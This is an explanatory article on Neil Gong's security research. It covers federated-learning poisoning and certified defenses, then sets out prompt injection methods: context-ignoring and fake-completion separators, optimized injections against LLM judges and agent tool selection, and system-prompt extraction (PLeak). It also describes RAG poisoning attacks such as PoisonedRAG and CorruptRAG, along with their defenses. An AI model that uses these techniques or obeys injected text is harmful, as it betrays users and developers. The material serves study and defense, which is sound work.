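# Neil Zhenqiang Gong on Prompt Injection and Poisoning Attacks Against Language Model Systems

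## Who is Neil Gong, and what did he work on before language models?

Neil Zhenqiang Gong is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Duke University. He studies how attackers can mislead machine learning systems and how to protect them. In recent years, much of his group's work has dealt with large language models, especially prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the data a model processes so that the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's. His approach to that problem comes from a decade of work on older systems, including image classifiers, recommender systems and models that many phones train together.

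Gong earned his bachelor's degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2010 and his doctorate in computer science from Berkeley in 2015. His doctoral adviser, Dawn Song, has co-written some of his prompt injection papers. According to his old page at Iowa State University, he became an assistant professor there in the fall of 2015. He moved to Duke in July 2019. A profile from that month, Pratt School of Engineering's *Neil Gong* (2019), describes his interests as how attackers might misuse machine learning and the weaknesses of machine learning itself. Duke University's *Neil Gong* page now lists a National Science Foundation grant, running from 2025 to 2029, for securing language models against prompt injection.

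Gong wrote most of the papers with current and former students. Among the former students, Jinyuan Jia went on to Pennsylvania State University, Binghui Wang to the Illinois Institute of Technology, Xiaoyu Cao to Meta, Minghong Fang to the University of Louisville and Hongbin Liu to Google DeepMind, according to Duke University's *Current Group Members* page. Jia and Wang also wrote PoisonedRAG with two coauthors. The paper describes an attack on systems that look up documents before answering, and people often link it with Gong, although he is not an author.

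### Some terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts, piece by piece, what should follow a given text. Developers train it first on a very large body of writing and then on examples of instructions and good answers, so that it tends to do what a prompt asks. An LLM-integrated application is software that sends an instruction and some data to an LLM and returns the model's response to a user. For example, a program that summarizes customer reviews combines the developer's instruction ("Summarize the following reviews") and reviews written by strangers into one prompt. The model has no sure way to tell the developer's words from the strangers' words in that prompt.

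Security researchers start from a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the review program, it might be sensible to assume an attacker who can post a review but cannot see or edit the developer's instruction. A result about an attack or a defense holds only under the threat model the researchers used.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. Pratt School of Engineering's *Gong Wins ARO Young Investigator Award to Secure Machine Learning* (2021) explains the difference with an email filter. In a poisoning attack, someone slips a particular line of code, marked "safe", into the filter's training data, and the filter later lets through malware that contains that line. With an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the training alone and makes a small, carefully chosen change to the input at the time of use, such as putting stickers on a traffic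 sign. In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts the training so that the model reacts to a hidden trigger, and later puts that trigger into an input. Prompt injection is mainly an attack on inputs.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. For example, a spam filter that blocks a fixed list of words looks effective until spammers learn the list. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) observed in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that strong adaptive attacks often break poisoning defenses supported only by test results.

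### Federated learning: an attack, a defense and another attack

Federated learning lets many devices train one model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current global model to the devices, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back an update, which lists the change to each of the model's parameters. The server combines the updates and adds the result to the global model. Google has used the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard.

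Averaging, the obvious way to combine updates, lets a single malicious client shift the result by any amount if it sends a large enough update. Researchers therefore proposed rules designed to resist such updates. The median rule takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Krum picks the one client model closest to its neighbors. These rules had mathematical guarantees, and people thought they were robust.

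Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, showed that Byzantine-robust methods were still vulnerable to poisoning. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for clients that may behave arbitrarily.) In their main setting, the attacker controls 20 of 100 clients and can send anything from them. Each round, the attacker estimates whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, then crafts updates to push the combined result as far as possible in the opposite direction. Against Krum, the attacker takes the current global model and shifts every parameter against its estimated direction. The other 19 malicious clients send near-copies so that the crafted model has close neighbors, and the attacker halves the shift until Krum selects that model. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the malicious clients send values just beyond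 the honest clients' highest or lowest values, which lets them do harm without standing out.

The test used a neural network that learned to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. With Krum, the attack raised the error rate from 0.11 to 0.75, even though the attacker knew only the data on the 20 compromised devices. The error rate rose from 0.06 to 0.28 with the median and from 0.06 to 0.14 with the trimmed mean. Ordinary data poisoning did far less, and flipping the labels of the training images on the same 20 devices left Krum's error at 0.10. These results are consistent with the guarantees, which bound the error only up to an unknown constant. Fang and colleagues pointed out that this constant matters a great deal in practice.

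The group's answer came a year later. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argued that the older rules fail because the server has nothing of its own to trust: from where it stands, any client could be malicious. So they gave it a small clean dataset, about 100 examples that people collect and label by hand. In each round the server computes its own update g₀ on this data and compares every client's update gᵢ with it:

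- cosine similarity: cᵢ = (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖)
- trust score: TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ)
- rescaled update: ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ
- global update: g = (TS₁ḡ₁ + … + TSₙḡₙ) / (TS₁ + … + TSₙ)

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of an update. The cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Setting negative scores to zero removes clients whose updates point against the server's, and rescaling prevents any client from gaining influence by sending a larger update.

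Suppose a model has just two parameters and the server's own update is (2, 0), with length 2. Two honest clients and one malicious client report:

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Honest B | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Malicious | (−30, 40) | 50 | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |

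A plain average gives about (−7.7, 13.7), which moves the first parameter the wrong way. FLTrust gives [0.6 × (1.2, 1.6) + 0.8 × (1.6, −1.2)] / 1.4, or about (1.43, 0), so the malicious client has no effect.

Cao and colleagues also attacked their own defense. They put FLTrust's formula into the optimization framework from the 2019 paper and assumed the attacker knew every client's update and the server's. On MNIST, with the digits spread unevenly over the clients, FLTrust's error was 0.05 without an attack and 0.06 under this adaptive one. The median rule's error rose from 0.06 to 0.43 under the attack designed for it. With the data spread evenly, FLTrust's error stayed at 0.04 even when 60% of the clients were malicious. Zeroing negative scores was essential, since a version without it reached an error of 0.90 under several attacks. FLTrust also needs a trusted dataset that is clean and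 reasonably similar to the clients' data.

It also has a weakness. If the malicious client in the toy example sends (7, 24) instead, its cosine is 0.28, so it gets a small positive score, and the global update becomes about (1.28, 0.32). One slight sideways push like this does little harm, but training lasts for thousands of rounds, and the pushes can add up.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, designed an attack that relies on this kind of accumulation. Earlier attacks, including the group's own, computed a new direction every round. Xie and colleagues tested the 2019 attack against the trimmed mean and found that, late in training, more than 40% of the signs in a malicious update flipped from one round to the next, so much of the damage cancelled out. The new attack picks a random direction at the start and keeps to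 it. After each round, the attacker uses a statistical test to check whether the global model has been moving in that direction. If it hasn't, the server is probably filtering out the fake updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

This attacker needs no data from honest clients and does not know which defense the server uses. With 240 fake clients alongside 1,200 honest ones, FLTrust's error on MNIST rose from 3.43% to 88.65%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. The attack left the model near random guessing or worse in 29 of the 45 combinations of nine aggregation methods and five datasets. Xie and colleagues then designed a detector that looks for clients whose signs never change, and evaded it by flipping a small random share of the signs each round. FLTrust had withstood an adaptive attack with far more malicious clients in 2020, but that attack optimized each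 round separately, so the result was evidence only about attacks of that type.

### Proofs instead of tests

A certified defense replaces the test with a proof that no attack of a stated size can change a prediction. The 2020 paper by Jia and colleagues gave such a proof for bagging, an old technique in which many classifiers, each trained on a small random sample of the data, vote on the label. If each classifier trains on a random sample of 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and an attacker has corrupted 100 of the 60,000, about 85% of the samples contain no corrupted image, and the classifiers trained on them vote as before. When the leading label is far enough ahead, the remaining votes cannot overturn it, whatever the attacker did to the 100 images.

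How far ahead is enough depends on the number of training examples n, the sample size k, and the gap between p₁, a lower bound on the leading label's share of the vote, and p₂, an upper bound on the runner-up's. For an attacker who alters existing examples, and leaving out tiny rounding terms, the largest number of corrupted examples that the proof covers is

r* = ⌈n · (1 − (1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2)^(1/k)) − 1⌉

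With n = 60,000 and k = 100, a gap of 0.8 gives 305 examples and a gap of 0.2 gives 63. In the experiment, which used 1,000 classifiers, the certified accuracy was 91.1% at 100 corrupted examples, meaning that at least 91.1% of the test digits get the right label no matter which 100 examples the attacker adds, deletes or rewrites.

Such a guarantee holds only up to its stated number. FLCert, a voting defense for federated learning, also has a certificate, but the attack by Xie and colleagues raised its MNIST error from 3.34% to 88.06% by using more fake clients than the certificate can cover. Bagging's guarantee also covers only changes to the training data, not adversarial examples at the time of use. It ensures that the label stays what it would have been without the poison, so a prediction that was already wrong stays wrong. Smaller samples tolerate more corruption but produce weaker classifiers.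 The figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the attacker can choose a new set of 100 examples for every test image, whereas a real attacker has to settle on one set. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) computed how many predictions a single poisoned dataset can change at once.

To improve their results on color photographs, Jia and colleagues built their classifiers on a ready-made network that turns images into features. They also assumed that nobody had tampered with this network. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) then showed how to plant a backdoor in that kind of network, so that the classifiers customers build on it inherit the backdoor. In one test, 99% of images with the trigger got the attacker's label, but the attack works only on customers who take the network from an untrusted source.

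### Privacy, generated images and other work

Gong's group has also used adversarial examples to protect privacy. *AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) considers companies that infer private facts about people, such as where they live, from their public app ratings. Changing an average of at most four ratings per user cut the accuracy of several such attacks, including some that adapted to the defense, by 75%. *MemGuard* (2019) applies the idea to membership inference, in which an attacker uses a classifier's confidence scores to work out whether a record was in its training data. The defense adds crafted noise to those scores.

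Gong next studied image generators. In Pratt School of Engineering's *AI is on a Runaway Cybersecurity Train*, he named fake intimate images of real people as a harm that AI was already causing. SneakyPrompt, a 2024 paper by Yuchen Yang, Gong and colleagues, examined how rewording a request can get it past the safety filters of text-to-image systems. A related series of papers, listed in dblp's *Neil Zhenqiang Gong* bibliography, tests watermarks, hidden marks that let a detector recognize an AI-generated image. In 2023, Zhengyuan Jiang and colleagues studied how someone might alter an image to evade such a detector, and in 2024 they proposed a watermark with a certified guarantee. Yuepeng Hu and colleagues published another attack in 2025.

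The rest covers a wide range of topics. The early papers on Duke University's *Neil Gong* page cover detecting fake accounts in social networks, inferring users' private attributes from their friends and behavior, and stealing hyperparameters, the settings a company chooses when it trains a model. Others deal with fake activity that skews recommender systems, and with local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. Later projects include IPGuard, a method for recognizing stolen copies of a classifier, as well as attacks on graph neural networks and pretrained encoders, audits of whether a model's developer used someone's data, and the security of deepfake detection. A 2012 paper listed in Duke University's *Other Projects* is about how the patterns on cone snail shells evolved.

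## How does a prompt injection attack work, and how often does it succeed?

Suppose a hiring manager uses an LLM-integrated application to screen job applicants. For each résumé, the application prompts the model for a yes or no answer on whether the applicant has at least three years of experience with PyTorch, a machine learning library. One applicant, who lacks the experience, adds a line to the résumé instructing the model to ignore the question and print "yes". If the model follows that instruction, the application reports that the applicant qualifies.

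The example comes from *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023). At the time, most writing on prompt injection consisted of case studies and blog posts. Liu and colleagues wanted a definition general enough to cover all the known attacks and a way to measure how often each one succeeds.

### The framework

In this framework, a task consists of an instruction and some data. The target task is the one the user wants done. Here its instruction, sᵗ, is the question about PyTorch, and its data, xᵗ, is the text of the résumé. The injected task is the one the attacker wants done, and it has an instruction sᵉ ("print") and data xᵉ ("yes") of its own. An attack A combines the résumé with the injected task to produce compromised data x̃:

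x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

A prompt injection attack modifies the target data so that the application accomplishes the attacker's injected task instead of the user's target task. Normally the application returns f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where f is the model, sᵗ is the target instruction, xᵗ is the target data, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. Under attack it returns f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃), where x̃ is the modified data. The attacker may choose any injected task, even one of the same kind as the user's. For example, a spammer might want a spam filter to judge a harmless message instead of the real one.

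The attacker knows that the application uses an LLM, but not which one or how the instruction is worded. The attacker can add any text to the data but cannot change the instruction or the model. (PoisonedAlign, a later attack from Gong's group, does change the model by poisoning its training.) The applicant also cannot test the résumé on the employer's system beforehand.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, someone asks for something the model would refuse as unsafe, such as instructions for making a bomb, and rewords the same request until the model complies. In prompt injection, the attacker replaces the task with another, which may be safe. Printing "yes" isn't dangerous, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not protect the hiring manager.

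### Measuring success

The attack success value (ASV) measures how well the model performs the injected task under attack. The evaluator compares each response with the correct answer to the injected task, scores it from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. A classification response scores 0 or 1, while a summary or grammar correction is scored by how closely it resembles a reference text.

Suppose the target task is to summarize news articles, and the attacker wants the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The evaluator tries ten pairs of articles and reviews. When asked directly, the model classifies nine of the ten reviews correctly. Under attack, it gives the same verdicts as before on eight reviews, including the one it got wrong, and summarizes the article in the other two cases. Seven of the ten responses are correct answers to the injected task, so the ASV is 0.7.

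The model actually followed the injected instruction eight times, so ASV depends on how well the model performs the injected task as well as how often it follows the injection. Liu and colleagues therefore also report a matching rate, which compares the model's response under attack with its response to the injected task alone. In the example, the matching rate is 0.8.

### The 2023 benchmark

The benchmark covered ten LLMs, from open models with 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4. It used seven tasks: detecting duplicate sentences, identifying hateful messages, filtering spam, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, correcting grammar, and summarizing. Each task served as both a target and an injected task, giving 49 combinations. Each ASV came from 100 randomly chosen pairs of examples.

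The five attacks differ only in the separator, the text between the original data and the injected task. The table gives each attack's average ASV on GPT-4 and on Google's PaLM 2. The figure for the combined attack on GPT-4 comes from *Prompt Injection Attacks*, a set of lecture slides by Gong.

| Attack | Separator | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | None | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Escape characters | A special character, such as a line break | 0.66 | 0.64 |
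| Context ignoring | A request to ignore earlier instructions | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Fake completion | A made-up answer to the target task, as if the model had finished it | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Combined | All of the above | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Even the naive attack, which adds the new task at the end, worked more often than not, even though the test used GPT-4's own feature for separating roles, with the instruction in the system message and the data in the user message.

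Under the combined attack, GPT-4 did the attacker's task about as well as if the attacker had been the user. Its ASV was 0.75, and when Liu and colleagues gave it the seven injected tasks directly, it scored about 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.41 for summarization to 0.96 for spam detection. The ASV of 0.75 therefore does not mean that GPT-4 resisted the attack a quarter of the time.

Across all ten models, the combined attack had an average ASV of 0.62 and a matching rate of 0.78. Changing the target task or adding worked examples of it to the instruction made little difference. The injected task mattered more. The average ASV was 0.89 for sentiment analysis and 0.34 for summarization, partly because summaries get low scores even without an attack.

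Larger models tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and ASV. The correlation between size and the matching rate, which allows for larger models being better at the injected tasks, was almost the same at 0.64. Liu and colleagues suspected that larger models are easier to attack because they are better at following instructions. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it covers only ten models and relies on sizes for OpenAI's models that the company never published. Liu and colleagues also tested ten defenses and found none sufficient.

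### Newer models

These numbers are out of date, since all ten models are from 2023 or earlier. Yuyang Gong (a different person from Neil Gong), Wang and colleagues, a group led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, ran a more recent test in *On Task, Off Track* (2026). The group suspected that models had learned to reject injections that obviously abandon the user's task but still accepted ones that stay close to it.

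Suppose a user asks a model to write a workshop announcement from planning notes that say the workshop starts at 10 a.m. An attacker who can add to the notes might tell the model to forget the announcement and print a single word. A subtler attacker asks for the same announcement with the start time changed to 11 a.m. Yuyang Gong and colleagues used an LLM to generate many of these subtler "near-target" attacks. Some aimed for incorrect answers and others for harmful ones, such as an accurate announcement that also reveals the organizer's private phone number. The researchers tested the attacks on seven LLMs and compared them with attacks that had a fixed goal. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

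On language tasks, attacks seeking an incorrect answer succeeded more often than attacks with fixed goals, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points depending on the model. They therefore succeeded on at least 9.3% of the samples for every model. For attacks seeking a harmful answer, the increase was 1.7 to 17.3 points. The gap was large even for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Fixed-goal attacks on it succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 36.7% for attacks seeking an incorrect answer and 18.4% for those seeking a harmful one.

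These rates can't be compared directly with the ASVs from 2023, because the tasks, scoring and number of tries differ. But the new rates show that a low score on the older kind of attack is poor evidence of safety. They may also understate the risk, because the researchers fixed the attacks in advance and used the same ones on every model. A real attacker could keep adjusting the text to suit one model.

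### Optimized attacks

The attacks in the 2023 benchmark were all written by hand. Liu and colleagues suggested that an algorithm might find more effective text, and Gong and his coauthors have since used algorithms to build several attacks.

The attacker first states the goal as a number to minimize. Let y be the output the attacker wants, δ the injected text, and p₁ to pₙ a set of simulated situations in which the model might meet that text. A typical loss is

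L(δ) = −[log P(y | p₁, δ) + … + log P(y | pₙ, δ)]

where P is the probability that the model produces y. If this probability is 0.01 in some situation, that situation adds 4.6 to the loss, and if it is 0.9, it adds only 0.1. The algorithm changes the text a little at a time and keeps the changes that lower the loss. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes are likely to help. One who doesn't can optimize against a stand-in, called a shadow model, and hope that the result carries over to the real one. Using many simulated situations makes the text more likely to work in a situation the attacker has not seen.

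JudgeDeceiver applies this to LLMs that act as judges, picking the best of several answers to a question. Developers use such judges to rank models and to produce training feedback. The attacker controls one of the answers and adds a short optimized sequence to it so that the judge picks it regardless of the other answers. In the first version of *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 questions with two small open models as judges. The attack succeeded between 88% and 93% of the time, compared with about 30% to 40% for a jailbreak algorithm adapted to the same purpose. It usually still worked when the two answers swapped places. It worked less well when there were more answers than the attacker had planned for. In one test, the success rate fell from 98% with four answers to 79% with five.

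Hand-written text did much worse in that comparison, succeeding roughly 10% to 20% of the time, but it was just a sentence praising the answer. The combined attack is stronger, and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) lists it among the attacks with consistently high success against LLM judges across multiple tasks and models. Shi and colleagues say the final version of the JudgeDeceiver paper also includes case studies of search engines, training feedback and tool selection.

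A later attack, ToolHijacker, targets how agents choose tools. An agent is an LLM-based system that takes actions, often by calling outside tools such as a flight-booking service. It typically chooses a tool in two steps. A search component retrieves the few tools whose descriptions best match the user's request, and the LLM then picks one of them. An attacker who publishes a malicious tool needs a description that gets it through both steps, so ToolHijacker writes one part to match likely requests and another to get the LLM to pick the tool. In one test, the first part alone got the tool retrieved every time but chosen only 5% of the time. The second part alone got it retrieved 65% of the time and chosen 63% of the time. With both parts, the agent chose the malicious tool 99% of the time.

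Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, assumed that the attacker could not see or query the target system. They optimized the description on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and then tried it on others. With one standard collection of tools, the attack succeeded 96.43% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 11.57% for the combined attack. Hand-written injections do badly here because the search step rarely retrieves text that has little to do with the user's request. On a second collection, with 9,650 legitimate tools, the attack succeeded 85.14% of the time. That was only slightly more often than PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack adapted to the same job, which succeeded 80% of the time.

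The victim in *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is instead the application's developer. Many developers treat their system prompt, the standing instruction they write for the model, as intellectual property and keep it secret. On Poe, a platform that hosts such applications, 55% of applications kept theirs secret. Hui, Yuan and colleagues optimized queries that make an application repeat its system prompt word for word. Optimizing for an exact copy of a long text all at once is difficult, so they began with the first few words of some example prompts and gradually extended the target to the full length. They also sent several queries to each application and compared the responses to work out the true text.

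The attack recovered the exact system prompt of 68% of 50 real applications on Poe, compared with 20% for hand-written queries. Such leaks remain a problem and can cause harm beyond the loss of intellectual property. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that let attackers use information from its leaked prompt to extract sensitive configuration files.

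Some agents browse the web by looking at screenshots, so an attack on them doesn't need any words. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), also known as WebInject, considers an attacker who controls a webpage and wants the agent to click on a particular spot, perhaps to start a download. The attacker changes the color values of the page's pixels by at most 16 steps out of 255, which people are unlikely to notice. But each type of monitor adjusts colors in its own way before the screenshot is taken, and attacks that ignored this step never succeeded in the tests. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the adjustment, so they could account for it when optimizing the pixels.

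On five small open models, the attack's average success rate was between 0.963 and 0.975. The best earlier attack, a pop-up with a fake completion, reached 0.345 on one model and much less on the others. Rewording the user's request made little difference. But the attacker needs the model's parameters, and Wang and colleagues did not test closed models such as GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence about agents built on them. MLLM-Refusal, a 2024 attack by Zedian Shao, Gong and colleagues, uses similar small changes to an image to make a model refuse harmless questions about it.

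### Does the definition still fit?

Some of these attacks don't fit the 2023 definition neatly. In PLeak the attacker is the user, and Liu and colleagues explicitly distinguish such attacks from their own framework, in which the user is the victim. Gong's slides nevertheless present PLeak as an example of prompt injection. The slides also distinguish prompt injection from adversarial examples, which change the data but not the task. EnvInjection combines the two by using the method of an adversarial example, with no readable instruction, to make the agent do something the user never asked for.

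The altered workshop announcement counts as prompt injection because the attacker may choose any injected task, including "write this announcement with a start time of 11 a.m." The benchmark includes no such attack. Even when the target and injected tasks were of the same kind, the attacker supplied separate data, and the test never checked for one wrong detail in an otherwise good answer.

An injection can also leave the user's task intact and add another, as with the leaked phone number. The application then does both tasks, so the words "instead of" in the definition no longer fit. The attack would still count as a success under ASV, which measures only the injected task. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe nine dimensions along which injections vary, including whether they replace the user's task or add to it. They found that most of the nine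 benchmarks they examined cover only a small part of the possible range.

Agents raise a harder problem, because users sometimes want them to follow instructions in data. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that tells the reader to send a completed report to an address. The agent should treat that sentence as content if the user asked for a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. The 2023 definition can handle this, since the document's own instructions belong to the target data and only an attacker's additions count as an attack.

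That definition works as long as there is a clean original to compare with. But an email asking for details of a company's stock market launch might be a routine request from a colleague or an attack by a stranger, and either way the sender wrote the whole message, so there is no clean original. A researcher who created the attack knows which it is, but the application cannot tell from the definition. Chang and colleagues therefore classify an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system's rules about whom to trust.

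*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a different standard, which compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and security controls but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email orders the agent to send the calendar, and it obeys. The 2023 definition counts this as a successful attack because the agent did the injected task, but Dongol's standard does not count it as a failure, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the email also makes the agent send a password reset code, the agent fails, since no genuine meeting request would have revealed the code.

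This standard doesn't count harmless obedience as a breach, and Dongol used it in a computer-checked proof that certain controls prevent leaks whatever the attacker writes. The standard applies only to leaks from agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted content. It doesn't cover the attack with the doctored résumé, because the applicant learns no secrets from the hiring manager's software.

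## How can poisoned data mislead a language model system?

The doctored résumé affects one decision by one application. An attacker can have a wider effect by corrupting the documents a system repeatedly consults or the data its model learned from. False documents usually mislead a system about particular questions, while corrupted training data can change how a model behaves on almost any task.

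### Retrieval-augmented generation

An LLM on its own cannot answer questions about events after its training or about a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by fetching relevant texts from a database and giving them to the LLM with the question.

The system first splits its documents into short passages. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question Q, the system computes an embedding for it too and scores every passage T:

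score(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and passages, and the dot means multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding the results. If embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 with a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 with one at (0.8, −0.6). The retriever picks the k highest-scoring passages, where k is often five, and the system puts them into a prompt and instructs the LLM to answer from them. The LLM has little to check them against besides what it learned in training.

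### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng, Binghui Wang and Jinyuan Jia, describes an attack that exploits this trust. Gong did not co-write the paper, but Wang and Jia are his former doctoral students, and Geng and Jia wrote the 2023 prompt injection benchmark with him.

The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the database. The attacker cannot read the database or query the LLM. In the paper's example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the false answer is Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple.

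A malicious text works only if the retriever picks it and the LLM gives the false answer after reading it. These two conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues filled the database with copies of the questions, the retriever picked them every time, but the LLM gave the false answer only 3% of the time. When they used false passages on their own, the retriever picked only about half of them, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time.

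PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text, one for each condition. The first piece is a copy of the question. For the second, the attacker asks GPT-4 for a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, checks whether an LLM gives that answer after reading the passage, and tries again if it doesn't. This took fewer than two tries on average in the main test. In the example, the finished text consists of a question about who the CEO of OpenAI is, followed by a statement that Tim Cook took the job in 2024.

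The main test used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection, and a database of 2,681,468 clean passages from Wikipedia. With five malicious texts per question, Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer 97% of the time. Five other attacks each succeeded less than 70% of the time. An attacker who knew the retriever's parameters could optimize the first part of each malicious text instead of copying the question, but this did no better. The attack is hard to notice because the malicious texts had almost no effect on other questions. The system retrieved them for 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions, and they changed none of the answers.

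The attack's advantage over simpler ones depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, another standard collection, false passages without the copied question succeeded every time because the retriever picked nearly all of them anyway.

### When clean texts outnumber poisoned ones

The 97% figure comes from a test in which the attacker added five texts per question and the system retrieved five. About 96% of the passages the LLM read were therefore malicious. Zou and colleagues also varied the mix:

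| Malicious texts among the five retrieved | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |

Retrieving more passages makes the attack less successful but does not stop it. On HotpotQA, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time when the system retrieved 50 passages, at most five of which were malicious.

A single false text can be so effective partly because the system may retrieve few relevant passages that contradict it. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. Gong is not an author of the paper, but his collaborator on the 2019 federated learning attack, Minghong Fang, is.

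Zhang and colleagues consider PoisonedRAG impractical because planting five texts per question takes a lot of effort and makes detection more likely. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses one. In that text, the attacker writes that many outdated sources give the correct answer, labels that answer incorrect, and claims that the latest data confirm the false one. This discredits the clean passages before the LLM uses them. When each attack could add only one text per question, CorruptRAG succeeded 89% of the time on GPT-4o and PoisonedRAG 52%.

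These rates are somewhat too high because both papers count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response. In one case, GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber. *Architecture Matters* (2026) counted only responses that were wrong. By that standard, a version of CorruptRAG succeeded 83% of the time on plain RAG but only 27% on the most robust of three designs that reason about conflicting sources. The choice of model also matters, since the five models in *RAGStress* (2026) were all nearly perfect with clean documents but differed widely when the documents contained falsehoods.

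Anyone can plant false text by editing Wikipedia or putting up a website, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But a false claim about a well-known company may be removed before the RAG system copies the page, and the attacker has to guess roughly what users will ask. Obscure topics are probably easier targets, since they have fewer editors and fewer competing passages. A company's internal database is harder to reach, unless the attacker works there or the system automatically stores emails and other messages from outsiders.

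### Falsehoods and orders

Prompt injection gives the model another task. In a PoisonedRAG attack, the LLM still does what the user asked, which is to answer from the documents, but the attacker has planted false information in them. For example, a line planted in the planning notes for a workshop is a prompt injection if it instructs the model to announce a start time of 11 a.m., but it is only false information if it states that the workshop starts at 11 a.m.

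A detector that looks for instructions will find none in such text. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that asks an LLM to spot injections. It caught 95% of the attacks that used an explicit order but only 10% of those that used CorruptRAG. In the CorruptRAG test it also flagged 20% of clean inputs, which is worse than flagging inputs at random.

### Defenses for RAG

Zou and colleagues tried several simple defenses. Rewording the user's question before retrieval, so that it no longer matches the copy in the attacker's text, only reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. They also tried filtering texts by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. This can expose gibberish, but GPT-4 had written the false texts fluently, and the filter could not catch most of them without also discarding many clean passages. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect because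 GPT-4 had worded each text differently.

Adding correct texts to the ones the LLM reads worked better in tests by Zhang and colleagues. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate with one malicious text from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. A defender would also need a trusted source of correct answers, and the system could then use that source directly.

Another approach resembles bagging, the voting method for which Gong's group proved a guarantee in 2020. The system divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, answers the question from each group alone, and combines the answers. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) explains that a corrupted minority cannot decide the result. This does not help when nearly all the retrieved passages are malicious, as in PoisonedRAG's main test. The 2026 paper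 also reports that a filter trained on clean data suppresses injected text, but that an attacker who edits about 1% of the characters recovers most of the attack's success rate.

In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to tell poisoned answers from correct ones using the LLM's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The second network caught about 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones. If only one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, it would raise about ten false alarms for each attack it catches. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the tests used small open models with at most 13 billion parameters.

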